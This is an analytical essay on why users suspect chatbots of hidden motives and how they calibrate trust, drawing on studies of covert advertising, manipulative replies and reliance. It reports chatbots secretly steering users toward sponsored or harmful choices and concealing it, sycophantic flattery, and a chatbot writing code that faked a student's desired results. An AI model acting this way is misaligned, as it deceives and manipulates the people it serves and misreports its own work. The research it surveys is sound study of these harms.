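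The companies have earned some suspicion. Apple let contractors hear recordings without clearly telling its users, and Amazon used Alexa interactions for ads before its policies made this clear. These cases are a good reason to give little weight to a company's silence about what it does with recordings. But they are better evidence that companies use the recordings they already have in undisclosed ways than that companies secretly record everything.

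The experiments are also evidence against constant recording by smart speakers. Dubois and colleagues played speech to the speakers for hundreds of hours and monitored what they sent, whereas nobody talked near the phones in the 2018 audit of Android apps. A continuous stream of sound would have been hard to miss. When a fault made some Google Home Minis transmit continuously in 2017, it became public and Google admitted it. A speaker that turned speech into text and sent it later might have escaped notice, but Schönherr and colleagues say that the speakers of the time lacked the computing power for full speech recognition. Phones have much more computing power, so these results are weaker evidence about phones.

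*Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) cites studies in which users were generally confused about when smart speakers record and what they capture.

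## When users suspect a chatbot of hidden intentions

A man asks a chatbot what colour of light will help him fall asleep. It recommends warm colours such as red and amber, then lists several bedside lamps with their prices. He didn't ask for a lamp, so he suspects the list is there for some reason other than helping him sleep. People who worry about smart speakers mostly worry about what data they collect, but chatbot users can also worry about what the chatbot is trying to get them to do.

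Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used almost this exchange in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a study of how people react to manipulative chatbot replies. The man's suspicion is an intention attribution, an explanation of a system's behaviour by a goal or motive of the system or its maker.

### Whose intention?

A user who suspects a chatbot of hidden intentions might mean that the model itself has a goal. Shi and colleagues note that training a model on people's ratings can favour flattery and agreement over accuracy. A model trained this way may act as if it wants the user's approval, although nobody told it to seek approval.

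He might instead mean that the goal belongs to a company, which is using the model to pursue it. The chatbot's operator could have a deal with a lamp maker, or could just want people to keep chatting.

The list may also be unintentional. Many online articles about sleep end with products to buy, and a model trained on them may have learned to do the same.

These explanations can overlap. Flattery may start as an accident of training, but if the company notices it and leaves it alone because flattered users come back, it becomes partly the company's choice. The man still has reason to care which explanation is right, because a law on advertising could stop a secret deal with a lamp maker but not a habit the chatbot learned from magazine articles.

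### When it helps to talk about goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining a complex system, which Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. The physical stance explains a behaviour in terms of the mechanisms that cause it, the design stance in terms of its purpose, and the intentional stance in terms of agency and intention. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the system would want and believe if it were a rational agent, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

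People can predict even a thermostat's behavior by attributing wants and beliefs to it. If it "wants" the room at 68°F and "believes" the room is at 65°F, it will turn on the furnace. But a thermostat can only switch the furnace on or off, so talking about its wants adds little. Such talk is more useful for a system that can reach the same result in many ways.

Suppose the man says that the lamps are too expensive. A chatbot trying to make a sale might suggest a cheaper one, or tell him that good sleep is worth the money. If he says he already has a lamp, it might find fault with that lamp. Someone who assumed that the chatbot had the goal of selling lamps could predict these replies without knowing how it works. If the chatbot had only copied a habit from sleep articles, it would be more likely to drop the subject. Continuing to push lamps after different objections is therefore better evidence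 of a goal than the original list was.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows how well a chatbot's behaviour can be predicted from its goal. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. The chatbot ran on one of five models from different companies, but the researchers found no significant differences in how persuasive the models were. Someone who knew only that the chatbot was trying to sell the sponsored books would have made about the same correct prediction for all five.

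The intentional stance doesn't show where a goal came from. In this experiment the researchers had written it into the instructions, but the conversations might have looked similar if the models had acquired it in training. The stance also doesn't show whether a model has anything like a desire, or whether it would pursue the same goal under different instructions. The man could be right that the chatbot acts as if it wants to sell him a lamp, but wrong to conclude that the company planned this.

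### Four ways to end up with the same lamp

If a chatbot keeps recommending one brand of lamp, the lamp maker may have paid for this. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot with paid placement. Their software identified the topic of the conversation and profiled the user. It then randomly picked one of ten products for that topic and instructed the model to work it into its answer.

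The operator may also have told the model to prefer the brand without being paid to, perhaps because the operator owns it. Or the man may have praised the brand in a chat in March, and the product kept a note of it. Or the brand may appear so often in the training text that the model tends to name it when someone asks about lamps and sleep.

The recommendation alone may not help much to separate these explanations. Suppose a chatbot with no sponsor would name a famous brand in 60% of its answers, and a chatbot paid to promote the brand would name it in 90%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If the brand is obscure and a chatbot with no sponsor would name it in 1% of answers, the ratio is 90. But an instruction from the operator or a note from March would also make the chatbot much more likely to name an obscure brand, so naming one is mainly evidence against the training text as the explanation.

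To tell the remaining possible causes apart, someone has to remove them one at a time. They would need to repeat each test many times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

| Why the chatbot names the brand | New account with no stored memory | Same model without the operator's instructions | After the sponsor stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid placement | Usually continues | Stops | Stops |
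| Operator's own instructions | Continues | Stops | No change |
| Stored memory of the user | Stops | Stops, if the notes are removed too | No change |
| Frequency in training text | Continues | Continues | No change |

Real products will not always match the table. An ad aimed at the man could disappear on a new account, as a stored memory would. A developer could also train a model to favour a sponsor, and the brand would then still appear after all instructions were removed. Some chatbots search the web before they answer, so the brand might come from whichever page they found that day. Paid placement may reach the model as an ordinary instruction, as it did in Tang and colleagues' chatbot, so an outsider may need to see a contract to know whether anyone paid.

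The man can run only the first test himself. Researchers can sometimes run the second, because some developers sell direct access to their models. The company that runs the chatbot could run a better test by choosing the sponsored products at random, as Salvi and colleagues did. Because they picked the sponsored books at random, neither a book's fame nor the reader's taste can explain why people chose the sponsored ones more often.

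When a search engine placed the sponsored books at the top of the results, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. The share rose to 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade. So talking to a chatbot had little effect without the instruction to persuade.

### Asking the chatbot

The easiest test is to ask the chatbot why it recommended the brand, but its answer is weak evidence of the real reason. The model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, and it may not have the relevant facts. It can't look up how often a brand appeared in its training text. In a system like Tang and colleagues', separate software picks the product, so the model has no record of why the software chose it.

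The operator may also have told the model to hide the arrangement. When Salvi and colleagues gave some of their chatbots this instruction, fewer people noticed that they were being steered. If the man asks and the chatbot replies that the lamp has excellent reviews, he learns almost nothing, because it would probably say the same whether or not someone had paid.

A confession isn't much better. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a leading question such as "You're paid to say that, aren't you?" could produce a false one. A confession deserves more weight if it includes something the man can check, such as a sponsor's name, but he should still check it somewhere else. One of Shi and colleagues' participants had noticed that ChatGPT's links often didn't match what it had told her, and said that if she asks which article it used, "it will name a wrong one".

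Tang and colleagues showed some participants a "Sponsored" notice that they could click to learn about the ads. Only a handful clicked it, while many more asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them. Such complaints tended to work with GPT-4o, the newer of the two models in the study, but GPT-3.5 often had trouble leaving the ads out. Even when a chatbot stops mentioning a product on request, the user doesn't learn why it mentioned the product in the first place.

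### Whom people blame

Shi and colleagues studied dark patterns in chatbots' replies. The term comes from interface design, where it refers to features, such as a hidden opt-out, that steer people into doing things they might not otherwise do. In extending it to chatbots, they deliberately left open whether anyone intended the replies to have this effect. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had all used a chatbot at least five times in the previous month.

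Each participant read 11 scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario included a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request, shown in random order. In one scenario, the chatbot congratulates someone for stopping their medication, and in another it claims to be a licensed counsellor. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative, which one the participant preferred, and who was responsible for any manipulation.

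Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised the list of lamps as manipulative, and only one of those 31 preferred it. Some tactics were much harder to spot. Only half objected when a user asked for honesty and the chatbot flattered them with an estimated IQ of 130 to 140.

The paper gives two overall recognition rates that don't agree. One is that participants recognised 82.9% of the manipulative replies, and the other is that they each recognised about 7.5 of the 11 (68%). The interviewer explained the tactic to anyone who had noticed nothing, so the higher figure may include people who changed their minds after the explanation.

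Some participants thought the chatbot's replies were meant to persuade them, while others said it was only predicting text. Still others agreed that it had no inner life but described it as if it cared about the user or felt disappointed.

Participants also divided the blame differently across scenarios. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. For made-up academic references in a reply, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six thought the user was responsible for being taken in by flattery. One participant could not decide: "I don't know who to blame - it just feels wrong".

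Participants may have asked themselves who would benefit. A fake licence makes the advice more persuasive, so it looks like something a company would want, whereas a fake reference looks like a malfunction. This is a reasonable way to guess, but it isn't reliable, because a model that has learned from text by real counsellors could claim to have a licence without anyone planning it.

The study can't show how often the participants were right about this, because the researchers wrote the replies. Its recognition figures also cover only the manipulative replies, so they don't show how readily people would suspect one that wasn't manipulative.

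### Errors that look like acts

People can also see intentions in behaviour that serves no purpose. For *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave them meaningless replies, then interviewed them. Participants who had studied computer science or often used language models took the nonsense for an error, while novices thought the model was acting on its own. Participants had found ChatGPT polite and soothing before, but afterwards it seemed to them an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

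Nonsense is poor evidence of a hostile plan, since a system with a plan would be more likely to say something that advanced it. The novices had probably never seen a language model break down, so they had no ordinary explanation for the nonsense. But this was a small interview study of an old model, and the two groups may have differed in more than experience.

Even people who recognise an error may respond to a chatbot as they would to a person. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. The apologies may not have caused the extra use, because students who point out mistakes may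 already be the keenest users. An apology is also text that the model produces, like the reasons it gives for a recommendation, and is weak evidence that it will do better next time.

### Being told what to expect

Users' ideas about a chatbot's motives depend partly on what other people tell them. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) tested this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. According to Medical Xpress (2023), more than 300 people talked to the same mental health chatbot. The researchers told some that it was caring, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives.

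Most people who expected a caring chatbot said afterwards that it was caring, and they found it more trustworthy than the other groups did. People who expected no motives generally reported none. But only 24% of those who had heard that the chatbot would try to manipulate them into buying its service found it malicious, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). So people didn't simply repeat what the researchers had told them. They may have judged the chatbot by its replies or been reluctant to think badly of it.

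The descriptions may also have changed the conversations. The researchers told MIT News that people who think differently about an AI system also behave differently towards it, and that this changes its replies. Someone who expects a caring chatbot may write more warmly, receive warmer answers, and take these as proof that it cares. This makes it hard to find out a chatbot's motives by talking to it, because users' beliefs about those motives influence the replies they get.

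In November 2024, Chen and colleagues tried more general messages by randomly assigning 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

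The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62, so even people who had just heard a language model described as a companion mostly denied that it had feelings. The companion video did not increase trust in the models' output, which averaged 4.31 among its viewers and 4.77 among people who had watched the tool video.

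In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it had no clear effect on how much they relied on Theta. People in every group, including those who watched no video, gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time.

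The machine video made people more careful about contradictions. Those who had watched it agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants. But they still agreed with 87% of the consistent answers, and half of those were wrong. Thinking of a chatbot as a machine may help people notice a visible flaw, but they can't use it to recognize that a fluent answer is false.

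### Motives that people missed

Some users imagine motives that aren't there, but many also miss real ones. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the decision with a neutral assistant, one that secretly pushed a harmful option, or one that also had a list of psychological tactics for doing so.

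In the decisions about money, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%, both much lower. In the emotional decisions, people switched about 42% of the time with the manipulative assistants and 12.8% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched, which suggests that a model with a hidden objective can pursue it without being told how.

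Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant still found it helpful. In the decisions about money, 13.2% of those who talked to the manipulative assistant without the list said they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those who talked to the one with the list. Nobody said this of the neutral assistant. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so others may have had suspicions they did not mention.

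Tang and colleagues' experiment shows that people can notice signs of advertising in a chatbot's responses and still explain them wrongly. The 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% noticed that the chatbot mentioned products or brands, but fewer realised that these were ads. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were "popular and trustable". Others mistook the advertisers' links for references to credible sources.

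The first participant attributed a paid placement to something like how often the brands appear in training text. This was a sensible guess, because both brands are well known and a chatbot with no ads could easily have mentioned them. A few people correctly suspected advertising. One wrote that the chatbot "absolutely was instructed to advertise to me", because most language models don't behave like that. This participant had a rough idea of how often chatbots mention brands when nobody is paying, which most users lack.

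Salvi and colleagues asked participants directly whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Only 22.3% of those the chatbot was trying to persuade said yes. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 14.6% said yes, although it still led 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book.

Far more people, 31 out of 34, spotted the list of lamps in Shi and colleagues' interviews, but that test was much easier. The interviewer asked about manipulation straight away, and participants could compare the list with a neutral reply. The lamps were also out of place because the user in the scenario hadn't asked for a product, whereas Salvi and colleagues' participants had come to choose a book and so expected recommendations.

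The chatbot also did much of its steering through its descriptions of the other books, which often included warnings or were brief and flat. Someone who looked only at the recommendation would have found nothing wrong with it.

People also reported steering when there was little of it. The paper's figures imply that about 10% reported it when the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally. So they were only about one and a half times as likely to report it when the chatbot was secretly persuading them.

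Suppose the man with the lamps thinks there is a 10% chance that his chatbot is secretly steering him, and that these rates apply to him. He should raise his estimate to about 14% if he feels steered, and lower it only to about 9.5% if he notices nothing.

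## What users think a chatbot can do, and calibrated trust

The man who suspected his chatbot of trying to sell him a lamp also has to decide whether to believe what it told him about warm light and sleep. The chatbot could be right or wrong about this whether or not a lamp maker sponsors it. His decision will depend on what he thinks chatbots can do.

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how laypeople form such theories. Participants interpreted terms such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own chats, and compared chatbots to familiar objects. All three can mislead. Someone who hears that a chatbot was built with machine learning may think it is learning from them, and someone who compares it to a search engine will expect it to look up its answers. People also have few neutral words for what a chatbot does, so the American and Indian interviewees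 in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* used words for human activities, such as "thinking".

### Looking answers up

In a survey described in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% of respondents thought an AI system answers a question by "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next.

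A language model contains no such database. Lin describes its weights as a compressed version of the training text that loses much of the detail. Models can reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, but they mostly recombine patterns from many sources. The difference matters most when the model lacks the information a user wants. A database returns nothing when it has no entry, so people who think a chatbot is searching one will take any answer as a sign that it found an entry, even though a model can write a fluent answer without having the information.

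The theory is closer to the truth for the many current chatbots that search the web and then write an answer from the results. Lin cites a test in which adding search results improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 33% to 49%. Some of the 45% may have had a chatbot like this in mind. But the model can still misreport a page, so a link under an answer does not guarantee that the page supports the answer.

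### Learning and remembering

In chats collected by Ammari and colleagues, one student corrected ChatGPT and then told it, "when I ask the question again say the correct answer and why". This could work within the same conversation, because the correction becomes part of the text the model receives. It would work in a new conversation only if the product had saved a note of the correction, because the model's weights don't change during use.

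Lin adds that an operator may keep records of conversations and use them to train a later model. So people who think a chatbot learns from each chat immediately are wrong about the timing, but they may be right that their words will be used to train a model. The theory that a chatbot remembers everything is also wrong, because the model receives only parts of what the product has saved and can lose the start of a very long conversation.

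Lin criticises the American Psychological Association for telling authors that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this ignores large differences in how products store and reuse data. Lin is right about the differences, but the warning still seems sensible for someone about to paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot whose data policy they haven't read.

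Experts are more likely to hold some of the other misconceptions on Lin's list of six. One is that a chatbot is just autocomplete and so can't do anything difficult. The model does predict the next token, but a product can also connect it to other software. On a genomics test, a model that could query biological databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Another is that a chatbot can only produce the average of the internet, but bland answers depend largely on settings and training the company chose. Some people also think that training on human ratings adds a removable filter to a neutral model, but this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

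Lin's last misconception has two opposite versions, that chatbots think like humans and that they understand nothing. Lin suggests asking which tasks a particular product can do reliably. This is good advice but hard to follow, because nobody can test a chatbot on every task. Users have to generalise from the few answers they have checked.

### Good at hard things, so good at easy ones

A person who can do calculus can almost certainly add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect the same of AI. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of their 414 school maths problems right, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on the problems that people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

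Participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on harder problems, but the drop was about half as steep as in other participants' predictions about a human. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI system, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI system. But after 60 rounds, 34% of the participants gave everything to the AI system. When Dreyfuss and Raux removed the AI system's name and other human touches and called it a "black box", only 15% did so. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size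 of this effect is uncertain. The mistake also made little difference to the number of problems solved. With ten problems of each kind, the best policy would solve about 14.4 on average, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI system.

Mistakes that no human would make can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had given a useless answer, which was understandable in some cases and bizarre in others. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is understandable, while one about baby food is bizarre. Of the parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second, or about 15 people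 and 6, went on to use the chatbot.

The parents could not have known that most of the chatbot's answers were good. A bizarre answer is a strong reason to replace a human adviser but a weaker reason to stop using a chatbot, and people need some experience with chatbots to learn this.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same pattern but didn't. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that participants saw a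 summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, so they had less need to guess its general ability from the kind of mistake it made.

Even the number of mistakes people saw had a surprisingly small effect on their bids. Those who had seen one mistake in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. At the success rates they had seen, using the tool would have been worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the second. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have doubted themselves.

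### From one question to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of tasks, 79 in all, from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

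Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change estimates, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise them. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, the model distinguished them correctly about 81% of the time. It predicted that people would revise more often after seeing a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

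These generalisations were sometimes badly wrong. The largest Llama-2 model solved a puzzle about which positions soccer players held after several swaps, then failed a nearly identical one. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second one right.

A more capable model can make this problem worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has ten questions of each of the three kinds. She soon finds the first model's limit, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets ten right answers. The second model impresses her, so she gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Whether she is better off depends on how much a wrong answer harms her.

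If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, a user should rely on the model only when she thinks its probability of being right is above α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' answers, weighting wrong answers by α. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392.

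They conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them, but their score doesn't quite show this. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong, and hardly at all on how many there were. The scores imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. So people seem to have been no more sceptical of GPT-4's mistakes than of the other model's, and GPT-4 made fewer. The gap between the two scores is also small and comes from only 500 pairs of questions.

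GPT-4 was the most capable model in the study, and much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are weak evidence of what current products can do. The way people generalise may have changed less. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with a different accuracy for each task. Each additional 10 points in a person's estimate of the system's accuracy at the end of one task went with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

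Biswas and colleagues say that rational users would judge the AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because a company that has built a good grammar checker may well have built a good travel planner too, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the AI's accuracy on each task separately.

Participants in the experiment also revised their estimates too slowly. Suppose a user expects a grammar checker to be right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten corrections, seven of them right. She then sees ten more, and four are right. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be (7 + 4) / (10 + 10), or 55%. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, which would leave her at about 62%.

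### Measuring trust

A user's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is at the task. The term comes from research on automation, where Lee and See used it in 2004 for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Researchers can measure it by asking people how confident they are in a system's answers or by observing which answers they accept.

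Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 of them right. He accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, so his overreliance is 16/20, or 80%. He rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so his underreliance is 4/80, or 5%. Suppose also that he replaces every wrong answer he rejects with the right one, and every right answer he rejects with a wrong one. The table compares him with three other users.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right in the end (of 100) |
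|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| Rejects more, and more accurately | 72 | 6 | 30% | 10% | 86 |

The first user is no better off than someone who accepts everything, because he loses as many right answers as he gains. The third does worst because he can't tell which answers to reject, even though he seems well calibrated, accepting 80% of the answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. The last user has twice the first one's underreliance and still does best. So neither overreliance nor underreliance alone shows much about how well a user does.

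Ratings of confidence raise the same problem. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by how confident the person was in them:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and the last part is the gap between the person's average confidence in the group's answers and the share of those answers that were right. Someone who is 95% confident in every one of the 100 answers has an error of 15 points, while someone who is 80% confident in every one has an error of zero but can't tell which 20 are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, or how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

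A model's own confidence can be miscalibrated too. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that miscalibration explains many failures that researchers usually study separately, and that measures such as expected calibration error miss much of the problem. These measures are especially limited for AI agents, which have to keep deciding whether to act, check their results or ask for help.

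### Why wrong answers are convincing

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to each option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

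People overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse than the models at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The models' explanations therefore left out information the models had about their own reliability. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were revised to express doubt in proportion to the model's own, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

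The size of the overestimate is harder to interpret. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who were used to chatbots doing better on everyday questions would have overestimated the accuracy of these answers even if their usual trust was about right. Participants' failure to tell good answers from bad is therefore the more important result.

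Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied which features of an answer people respond to. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They then gave 308 people difficult questions and prepared answers from a fictitious model. Half the answers were wrong. The answers also varied in whether they included an explanation and whether they included links to sources.

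Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, but reduced acceptance of wrong ones. An explanation is easy to produce for either kind of answer, so it is weak evidence that the answer is right. A source is more useful because people can check it. But participants who know a study is about answering questions may click on more sources than they would at home, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked on sources.

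People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that people went along with consistent answers more often than self-contradictory ones. The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment arose naturally, in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. A contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer, but most of the explanations for wrong answers had none.

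These experiments mostly address the risk of people accepting too much advice, but rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher at diagnosis than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those who couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors with access may have rejected correct suggestions, or asked questions that didn't make full use of the model's abilities. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI system assessed each case separately before the system combined their views. The doctors then scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

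### Competence and motives

All these measures concern trust in a chatbot's competence. The man with the lamps also has to decide whether to trust its motives, and he can't judge those from its factual accuracy alone. If he checked 100 statements about light and sleep and found them all true, the chatbot could still be leaving out every lamp but its sponsor's. It could also mention the other lamps but describe them flatly, as Salvi and colleagues' chatbot did with unsponsored books, and still say nothing false.

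The pattern of a chatbot's mistakes can help a user judge whether it is unreliable or has a hidden motive. If it gets 20 answers about lamps wrong and the mistakes help several brands about equally, it is probably just unreliable. If 18 of the mistakes make the same brand look better, the user has reason to suspect a motive, although the training text could have given the model the same bias. A user who doubts the chatbot's competence can check its answer, but one who doubts its motives should also get a recommendation from someone with nothing to gain, because the chatbot may not have mentioned the best lamp.

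In practice people probably mix the two. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that users became more cautious after a chatbot gave them deceptive information, but came to trust the technology more when they saw advantages in using it. A chatbot's usefulness is a good reason to keep using it but weak evidence of what its maker wants.

### Using a chatbot without trusting it

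Continued use can't measure trust either. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. All but one used chatbots, and 35 said chatbots make things up. One student had asked a chatbot about sterilising lab specimens, and it recommended treating live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them.

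The researchers describe a cycle that keeps people using a tool they distrust. After a failure makes the user aware of a risk, the user finds a way to reduce it, such as checking answers elsewhere (31 of the 36 did this), and then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk. The cycle repeats when the chatbot fails again.

One doctoral student had relied heavily on ChatGPT to write statistical code, then noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. ChatGPT had added a function that generated the results the student hoped to see. By then the student had also forgotten how to do basic steps without help. The student now looks in documentation and academic search engines first, and uses the chatbot as a last resort.

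Nearly all the participants (35) limited what they used chatbots for, and 22 had stopped using them for particular tasks. One no longer asked them to find research papers because sifting out the invented ones took as long as an ordinary search. This looks much like calibrated trust, since these students trusted the same chatbot for some tasks and not for others. But Viana and colleagues did not test the chatbots, so nobody knows whether the students' limits matched what the chatbots could do reliably. Students also set some limits for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as wanting to practise a skill or keep personal information private.

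Viana and colleagues interpret continued use as a kind of compliance, because students who refuse may fall behind those who don't. The interviews only partly support this. Seventeen participants mentioned demands from institutions, but 29 said chatbots saved them time, and nine of the 15 non-native English speakers said chatbots put them on a more equal footing. Many participants seem to have decided that a flawed tool was still worth using.

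### When the chatbot changes

A user's correct belief about what chatbots can do can be out of date a year later. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model got 8% of them right. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. Fable used tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but someone who decided in early 2025 that chatbots couldn't answer such questions should have changed their mind by now.

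Ordinary learning from experience is too slow when the model behind a chatbot changes. Suppose a researcher saw a chatbot answer 8 of 100 questions of one kind correctly in early 2025, and now sees a new one answer 7 of 10. If she counts all the answers equally, her estimate is 15/110, or about 14%, but most of that evidence comes from a different system. She should give the old answers much less weight, which requires knowing that the model has changed. She may not notice, because the product may still have the same name and look the same.

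People also like to retell old failures, so the stories can keep circulating after the models that produced them have been replaced. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* appeared in November 2026, but it opens with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and includes the well-known mistake of counting two Rs in "strawberry". The mistake is a fair example of a confident error, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a current model will get wrong.

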